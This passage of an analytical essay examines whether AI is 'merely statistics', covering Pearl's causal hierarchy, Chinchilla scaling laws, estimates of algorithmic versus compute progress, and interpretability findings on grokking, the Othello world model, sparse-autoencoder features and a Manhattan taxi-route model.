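The drug does harm, but we could only calculate this because we knew that severity came first and influenced the doctors' choice. Suppose instead that the hospital had given the drug to a random half of the patients, and that nurses had recorded severity a week later. The table could contain the same numbers, but now the drug would have made many cases mild. The right comparison would be 70 per cent against 50, so the drug would help. We could not tell which story was true even with a million more rows of the same data. Pearl says of his own three-variable example that no pattern in the data can confirm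 or refute the assumptions behind the calculation.

A structural causal model specifies how each variable arises from its causes and from chance. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that observations almost never determine what such a model implies about interventions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a version of the theorem in which the exceptions have measure zero, which means roughly that a model picked at random has no chance of being one. Researchers get around the theorem by adding assumptions, some of which rest on background or expert knowledge, according to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021).

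#### Text that reports experiments

Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem is sound, but it applies to language models only if their data are all observations from the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy. Butkus (2025) accepts the hierarchy but argues that it does not limit networks trained on prediction to learning associations. A learner can passively receive the results of other people's experiments. For example, a medical journal may report that patients randomly assigned a drug recovered less often than the rest. A model that learns to predict that sentence has learned an association between words, but those words describe the effect of an intervention.

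Pearl himself has accepted this. When Dana Mackenzie, his co-author on *The Book of Why*, asked him in Amstat News (2023) whether AI programs were still stuck at the first level, he said that the restrictions no longer hold "because the data is text", and that text may contain information about the two higher levels. People who quote the curve-fitting charge against language models should also quote this answer.

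*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless restates the charge, and adds that a model that seems to reason about causes must be drawing on regularities in its training data and not on "genuine causal understanding". The theorem doesn't support that contrast, because a model could get the right answers from those regularities if they include the results of thousands of trials.

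A better objection is that the model may only be repeating what it has read. Zečević conjectures in *Causal Parrots* that language models get causal questions right when their training text already stated the relevant causal facts, and reports some experimental support from the models of the time. If so, a model couldn't answer causal questions about a drug that nobody has tested. It would also repeat errors from bad sources, since newspapers often report that people who take something live longer, but don't ask how those people differ from everyone else.

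Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, thinks that models do more than repeat text. Training exposes a network to similar passages in many contexts, so it can learn which words change what follows and which don't. He compares this to an experimenter who varies one circumstance at a time. *Models with a Cause* gives this view some mathematical support by proving that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from sequences of tokens if their order in time is known and standard assumptions hold. But that causal model describes how words depend on earlier words, and Pietsch accepts that it matches the world only if the developers chose the training text well.

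Text also contains methods, and textbooks explain confounding and give Pearl's formula. A model that could apply the formula to a new hospital's records, using the fact, found in other texts, that doctors judge severity before they prescribe, would produce an answer that no text contained. Epidemiologists work in much the same way. The theorem doesn't settle whether models can reliably apply a general method to unfamiliar cases, which has to be tested by experiment.

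#### Agents that act

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from the results of its own actions. An agent that edits a program and runs it, for example, intervenes and sees what happens. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post about the same interview, reproduces Pearl's answer that such a learner can't infer anything about a move it hasn't tried, or tell from trying A and B separately what will happen if it does both.

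He is right that the separate results don't determine the combined one. Two drugs might each raise recovery from 50 to 60 per cent, and together raise it to 70 or lower it to 20. But a doctor couldn't predict the combined effect from those results alone either, and would use knowledge of chemistry and similar drugs. A model can draw on written knowledge of the same kind. It can also test the combination, if it has patients and permission for a trial.

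*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) tested something close to this. People and language models chose which objects to try on a detector to find out which ones set it off. Sometimes one object was enough, and sometimes the detector needed several together. Some of the best models reached conclusions nearly as accurate as people's, though models often chose less efficient tests. Both people and models did worse when the detector needed a combination. The study used a small artificial world where experiments cost nothing, so it tells us little about medicine, but the results are evidence against the idea that language models can't learn from interventions at all.

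The reply that agents can learn by acting has a practical limit, because agents get most of their practice on tasks that a computer can score, such as programming and mathematics. Running a million programs that crash teaches an agent mainly about programs, and won't teach it how a new tax affects a town.

### Limits on ability and limits on description

Even if the argument from meaning is sound, it may put little limit on what the systems can do. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models' sentences mean nothing, an even stronger conclusion than Bender and Koller's. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they hold that only the speaker's intention decides which. In their view, language models have no such intentions. They argue partly that a model encodes "bat"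 identically in both senses. That is true of the token as it enters the network, but later layers adjust its representation to the surrounding words.

Their conclusion, as they say, doesn't make the output any less useful. A reader who asks whether any mammals can fly and gets an answer about bats will take "bat" to mean the animal and learn something true. They call this "ersatz meaning" and think people can gain knowledge from it.

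Bender and Koller faced a similar choice over translation. Some programs had begun to learn translation from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their thesis. The alternative was to say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That would save the thesis, but people could no longer use it to predict what machines will fail at, and translators could still lose work to these programs.

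Part of the argument does imply a limit on what a system can do. A system that has never received information about what coconuts look like can't pick one out, whatever we call its inner states. In her 2026 lecture, Bender tells her audience to ask whether a system's input contains enough information to produce accurate output. That is a good test, and the answer depends on the task. A company's accounts may contain everything needed to find an error in them. A typed description of a rash may not be enough for a diagnosis, and a photograph might help.

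Pearl's argument sets a firmer limit. If the data fit both a helpful drug and a harmful one, no amount of computing power can determine whether the drug helps or harms. The same limit applies to people. Pearl would answer that people interpret the data using a causal model of the world. They do, and the model often settles the question. But people build that model by acting, watching others act and being told things, and AI agents can now learn in the same ways, though with far less experience of the physical world.

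So the argument is a reason to expect slower progress in areas like drug trials and education policy, where the missing information takes years to collect, than in programming, where an agent can run its own experiment in seconds. For the same reason, people will probably keep an advantage for a time in jobs where they know things about the situation that nobody has written down or measured.

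## What computing power contributes

The arguments from meaning and causation both concern missing information, which more computing power can't supply. The everyday claim also holds that AI has improved only because companies keep buying more computing power. People usually take this as a reason to expect little further progress, since a field without new ideas would stall once the money or chips ran out.

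### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss fell smoothly as developers increased the number of parameters and the amount of text and compute. Pietsch calls the relationship "almost law-like" because it held as compute varied by a factor of 100 million.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted what became the best-known formula:

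loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with a perfect model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict with certainty what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a bigger model and more text.

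Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and comparing it with Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points more than Gopher.

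The constants in the paper were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of its graphs and fitted the formula again. They found that the original software had stopped searching for the best fit too early, and that the paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected ones imply about 20:

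loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2,085.43/*D*^0.3658

The two exponents are nearly equal, so the model and the text should grow at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to *C*^((*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*)), where *C* is compute. With the corrected exponents, ten times the compute changes that ratio by only about 6 per cent.

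The corrected formula gives the following results for a model of Chinchilla's size and for one trained with ten times the compute.

| | Chinchilla's size | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Total loss, including *E* | 1.974 | 1.921 |

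The total falls by 0.053, or less than 3 per cent. (The original constants would give a fall of 0.067.) No training can remove *E*, but the removable part falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. Each halving of that part takes about 50 times as much compute.

The 2022 formula is now mostly of historical interest. Its 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Van Duijn and colleagues write that developers now train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. The formula's constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web pages and got 0.353 for both exponents. The formula describes Hoffmann and colleagues' own models well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with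 a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its forecasts get worse the further they extrapolate from the models used to fit it.

### Small changes in loss, large changes in ability

An average fall of 0.053 per token adds up to 53 over a real text of 1,000 tokens, so the larger model gives the whole text a probability roughly 10²³ times as high as the smaller model does.

The average loss also doesn't show which tokens a model has become better at predicting. Some tokens are easy to predict, like "of" in "the capital of France", and others are almost impossible, like a stranger's surname. Suppose one token in 50 depends on working something out, such as the result of a sum, and the probability a model gives to the correct token in those cases rises from 10 to 90 per cent. The average loss falls by only 0.044, even though the model now gets most sums right and used to get most of them wrong.

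Errors also compound. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 80 per cent of the time will get the whole calculation right 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it will get the whole calculation right 60 per cent of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did much better. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from scoring that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. When they measured how far each arithmetic answer was from the right one, the improvement was smooth. But the choice of metric may not explain every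 case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the metric gave partial credit.

An artefact of all-or-nothing scoring can still matter for a forecast about society. A firm that needs correct invoices has little use for one with a single wrong digit, so its view of a model may change abruptly even though the model's skill improves gradually. Work by Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that someone who measures partial success may see the change coming.

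### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for the importance of compute in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had beaten methods that built in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Sutton described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge helped at first but later held the programs back. He thought search and learning were the two kinds of method that could keep improving with more compute.

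The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered a few days later that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. Image-recognition networks worked well partly because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture. People had also collected and labelled the training images. Chess and Go are also limited as examples because they have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of practice games at little cost. Most jobs don't allow that kind of practice.

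Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that they use a lot of computation but also take in a lot of human knowledge from text people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

Sutton's essay compared methods and argued that some gain much more from extra compute than others. It is easy to misread as a claim that methods don't matter.

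### Better methods and better data

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured this difference. Earlier research had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of language model performance by a factor of about 22,000. Developers also increased the compute they used by a factor of ten million over about a decade. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, compute would account for about 60 per cent of the combined gain and algorithms for 40.

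Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small model one at a time to find out where the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency came from. Most of the innovations had made the model less than twice as efficient. They also compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can relate each token directly to earlier ones. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

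Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the experiments could account for a gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that came from two changes, the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If this is right, it makes little sense to credit the gain to compute or algorithms alone, because the best algorithm was worth much less without the compute. However, the experiments used models with under 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude beyond them.

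The same effect can inflate companies' estimates of their own progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example. A company uses 10²⁵ operations to train its 2025 model and 3 × 10²⁵ for its 2026 model. With the 2025 methods, matching the new model would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient.

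Estimates of current progress vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the yearly gain from algorithms at 1.6 times, with data and model size held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Anson Ho wrote *The least understood driver of AI progress* for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. His personal best guess is about 10 times for algorithms and data together, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level falls after another developer has reached it. Matching a level is easier than reaching it first, partly because a developer can train a new model on a stronger model's output.

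The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. If compute grows *c*-fold and efficiency *s*-fold, compute's share of the combined gain is ln *c*/(ln *c* + ln *s*).

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's implied share |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 76% |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 57% |
| Ho | 10 times | 39% |
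| MIRI | 60 times | 26% |

These shares are rough, since the estimates measure different things and the calculation treats compute and efficiency as separate. The statistical methods are also fragile. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) attributes to algorithms whatever compute doesn't explain, but its estimate of what compute explains was much lower for Meta's Llama 3.1 models than for earlier Llama models. Still, even the lowest estimate attributes about a quarter of the gain to something other than compute.

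Much of what is called algorithmic progress may be better data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the term is a misleading name for all improvements that more compute doesn't explain, though he admits he offers no detailed evidence. Ho finds this view plausible because developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the skills they want. Training on another model's output can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train.

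### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers have also changed how they use compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on further training a smaller model. xAI used half of Grok 4's training compute for reinforcement learning. The 2022 formula describes only pretraining, so it doesn't cover either choice.

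In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, an early reasoning model, on tests of science and mathematics. Roughly half of o1's advantage came from reinforcement learning and remained when a model answered without a chain of thought. The rest came from longer computation when answering.

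Extra computation while a model is answering a question helps most when someone can check the result. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 88 per cent. Without the check, nobody knows which attempt to use. The cost recurs with every question, whereas a company pays for training once. Hardware is changing to meet this demand. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

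### The falling cost of a result

The price of getting a given result from AI has fallen much faster than the price of computing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price at which any model reached a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which they estimate is six times as fast as the price of computing has fallen. If progress came only from buying more compute, the two prices would have fallen at about the same rate, so cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the drop.

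In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for four hundredths of a cent a question. The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

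*The Price of Progress* found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. Commenters on Roodman and Bye's article raised two good objections. First, many AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the price cut. Second, finished work costs more than the model's answer because it includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval. Those costs probably fall more slowly.

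### Whether data or returns will run out

The scaling laws suggest that progress might slow, because cutting the removable loss by another third takes ten times the compute. Text could also run out. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute in Our World in Data's figures, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If OpenAI had used all of it for pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 56 trillion tokens. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. At the same ratio, a model with 29 times Astra's compute would need all of them. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, developers would reach that point around the start of 2029. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post that shares Beren's essay of the same title, similarly forecasts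 that data will run out between 2028 and 2031, and adds that the need to build new chip factories will slow progress further.

That calculation assumes developers keep relying on new human text. They can also reuse old text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text, although further repetition soon lost its value. Reinforcement learning also produces new training material, but mostly in fields like programming, where a computer can score the model's attempts. A shortage of text could therefore slow progress more in history or law.

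So far, the newest measurements show no slowdown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report fast improvement in the skills needed for AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, a score that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

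The evaluation organisation METR also spent eleven weeks studying progress inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration by helping with the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

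These results call for caution. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Benchmark scores may also rise faster than usefulness. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

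Models can also improve rapidly despite diminishing returns to compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. With spending rising that fast, models could keep improving at the same pace even if each extra operation contributed less than the one before. The scores alone can't show what would happen if the spending levelled off.

### What "merely computing power" gets right

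The sceptics are right that compute has been indispensable. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs was modest at small scale, which supports a version of that claim.

If the best methods pay off mainly at large scale, they favour companies that can already afford many chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

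Finally, AI's dependence on computing power is a real vulnerability. Progress has relied on spending that grows severalfold a year, which no company can keep up indefinitely. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, developers would still have better data and cheaper ways to reach known results, but they would lose the growth in scale that made their most important methods valuable.

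## What a network learns while predicting text

More compute lowers a model's loss, but the loss doesn't show how the network makes its predictions. People who call AI merely statistics usually mean that a network predicts from what it has learned about which words go together, and has nothing more general to use on an unfamiliar case. Researchers can check this, because they can record every number inside a trained network and change any of them. Those who work in mechanistic interpretability do this to try to work out which computation a network has learned.

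### Probing and intervention

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network produces for a token. A probe is a small separate program that predicts some fact from those numbers. For example, to test whether a network's activations show that a text is about a bridge, researchers run the network on many texts, some about bridges and some not, and record the activations **x**. They then fit a linear probe, the simplest kind, by choosing weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w** · **x** + *b* is positive for the bridge texts and negative for the rest. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain that information.

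The network may not use that information, though. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations while keeping the text the same, then check whether the output changes as it should if the network relied on them. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because a probe only finds an association and, as Pearl explains, testing a cause requires an intervention.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a case where the two methods disagree. They gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. In the largest models of three families, a probe could identify the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the model began the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear". In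 Google's Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the new lines rhymed with the substituted word. In every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, the swap had little or no effect. Those models took the rhyme from the word "fright" itself, not from the information at the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is much larger than the uncertainty.

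Interventions can mislead too. Ma and Rui acknowledge that activations inserted by hand might influence the output in ways the model's own activations normally don't.

### From memorised sums to a rule

Researchers have worked out one small network's method almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 113 positions, so 55 + 71 = 13. They trained the network on only some of the 12,769 possible sums and did not give it the rule.

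At first the network memorised the sums in its training set. Its accuracy on them soon reached 100 per cent, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the set, accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

By then the network was adding numbers *a* and *b* as follows.

1. It represents each number as a position on a circle, by the cosine and sine of an angle. For *a*, the angle is 2π*ka*/113, where *k* sets how far round the circle each step goes.
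2. It combines the two positions using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives the position of *a* + *b*. A full turn leads back to the start, so the network never has to subtract 113.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it turns back by the angle for *c* and takes the cosine of what remains. The score is 1 when *c* is right and lower otherwise.

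One circle would not be enough. With *k* = 1, the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 1, but its neighbour 14 scores 0.998. On a second circle with *k* = 40, 14 scores only −0.61, but 16 scores 0.99 on the first circle and 0.93 on the second. The network used five circles, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues also explained the jump. At various points in training, they switched off the parts of the network that do the trigonometry, and then switched off everything else instead (recounted in Beckmann and Queloz, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). They found that the general method had been growing gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor, and that the jump came later, when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on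 this work, stresses the same order of events.

The networks grokked only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty favours one compact procedure over thousands of stored answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly treats training on this task as a competition between mechanisms that memorise and mechanisms that generalise.

The network computes the right answer to sums that were not in its training data, using a method nobody programmed. This shows that a system fitted to examples can do more than store and blend them. But such a method was unusually easy to learn here because all the data followed one exact rule. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that other networks learned a different algorithm for the same sums, or ran several in parallel.

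### The Othello network

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own colour. One move can change many squares, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and it learned to predict legal next moves although it was never given the board or the rules. They also left all games with a certain opening out of its training, about a quarter of all possible games, and the network still made legal moves in those games.

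They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. Linear probes that looked for black and white discs got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, but more complex probes cut the error to 1.7 per cent. The complex probes might have worked out the board themselves instead of finding it in the network. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg largely removed that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Their linear probes looked for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and were over 99 per cent accurate. Both teams also edited the activations to flip or erase a disc, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

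Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, published in October, asks how much of that accuracy anyone could get cheaply. A program can guess a disc's colour from who placed it and ignore flips altogether. Garg found that such a program gets 80 per cent of squares right, where chance would give 46. A probe only counts as evidence to the extent that it beats this floor, so Garg scores it as

(probe's accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

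The early linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80 set by ignoring the flips, so its result is (0.74 − 0.80)/0.20 = −0.30. A more complex probe covered 45 per cent of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. The probe for "mine" and "yours" covered 92 per cent, with an accuracy of 0.99 against a floor of 0.81 (Garg calculated the percentage before rounding). The objection therefore defeats one early result but not the main one. Garg's method doesn't test whether the network uses the information, but the interventions had already tested that.

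Later work has extended the finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they all learned the board and represented it in similar ways. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with conflicting rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. The networks used largely the same internal board for both games. An edit to that board derived from one game's activations changed the predicted moves in the other game almost as effectively.

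The network also uses cruder methods. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short if-then rules describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. For instance, a neuron may respond when a certain diagonal makes a certain move legal. Silencing the neurons for one such pattern hurt predictions along that pattern far more than along others but rarely removed the move altogether, so other mechanisms must also contribute. Beckmann and Queloz add that the network seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when few squares remain and shortcuts work nearly as well.

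### Features and circuits in language models

Language models have to represent far more than 64 squares. Interpretability researchers use the word feature for a direction in the space of activations that stands for one thing, such as a place or a grammatical property. A model appears to hold more features than it has neurons because their directions can overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and because of it a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated features.

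To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a very large set, then rebuild the original list from those items. People name an item by looking at which texts activate it most strongly.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found millions of features. Beckmann and Queloz describe the best-known one, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs, in several languages, and in descriptions that didn't name it. The method found this feature without labels. Its values were highest only for that bridge, so it wasn't a general feature for landmarks. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

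A table of word sequences could not contain anything like this, because the photographs and the various descriptions share no words. But intervening at ten times the maximum is drastic, and the autoencoders have known faults. Beckmann and Queloz cite work in which autoencoders split one concept into several features or picked up statistical artefacts.

A circuit is a set of components that work together on a task. One of the simplest, the induction head, lets a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again, one component has already marked "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael", and a second finds the mark and makes "Jordan" more likely. The same circuit works for random tokens, so it doesn't depend on how often the two names appear together elsewhere. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced more elaborate circuits in larger Claude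 models, including one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that tracks how close a line of text is to its maximum length.

Newer work suggests that such neat accounts leave a lot out, because a model can do what looks to a person like one task in more than one way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the wording or difficulty of four simple tasks and looked for the circuit behind each version, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Only 43 of 136 pairs of versions had circuits that each also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other version. One task listed objects in boxes and asked what was in one of them. The circuit for questions about the first object reproduced 93 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27 per cent on questions about the eighth.

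### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Ordinary addition in a language model is messier than modular addition on 113 positions, which has an elegant solution. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do sums with what they call a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple numerical pattern and favours answers that fit it. They classify one neuron, for example, as responding to results between 4 and 6. It favours "5" most strongly, along with "005" and "05", but also promotes irrelevant numbers such as 948. No single neuron adds the numbers. The model produces the right answer because more of the heuristics favour it than favour any other.

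Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 similarly used separate mechanisms for different parts of the sum 36 + 59. One estimated the answer at about 92. Others computed that its last digit was 5 and that its last two digits were 95, and combining these results with the estimate gave 95.

Sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence that a large model can do a task well without having found the general method. A person who learns column addition can apply it to numbers of any length, whereas a set of heuristics that covers three-digit results may be useless for thirty digits. The heuristics still do more than recall memorised sums. The last digit of a sum, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a mechanism that uses this fact works for pairs that weren't in the training data. The weakness with long numbers is easy to avoid in practice, since an agent can pass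 the sum to a calculator.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, make a careful case that a network can predict well and still have a bad model of the world. They point out that making legal moves in a game is little proof that a program has learned the state of the board. If players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time.

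Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The street network has 4,580 intersections. A model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions between new pairs of places 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then tested it in two ways.

The first test compared two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The same turns are possible after both, but the model's predictions were consistent with this only about 10 per cent of the time. The second test forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1 per cent of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent cut it to 8 per cent. The researchers also drew the map implied by another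 model's output, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

That other model had learned from random walks through the city, and did much better with detours. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its activations and found an accurate map. Their probe could reliably identify 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also changed the taxi's position in the activations to an intersection next to its destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model usually chose the correct turn from the new position.

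The model made errors because it lost track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, and on long rides far from the destination, the signal for the current position can become weaker than the signal for a wrong intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success in the detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. So the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the output was much worse than the one inside the model.

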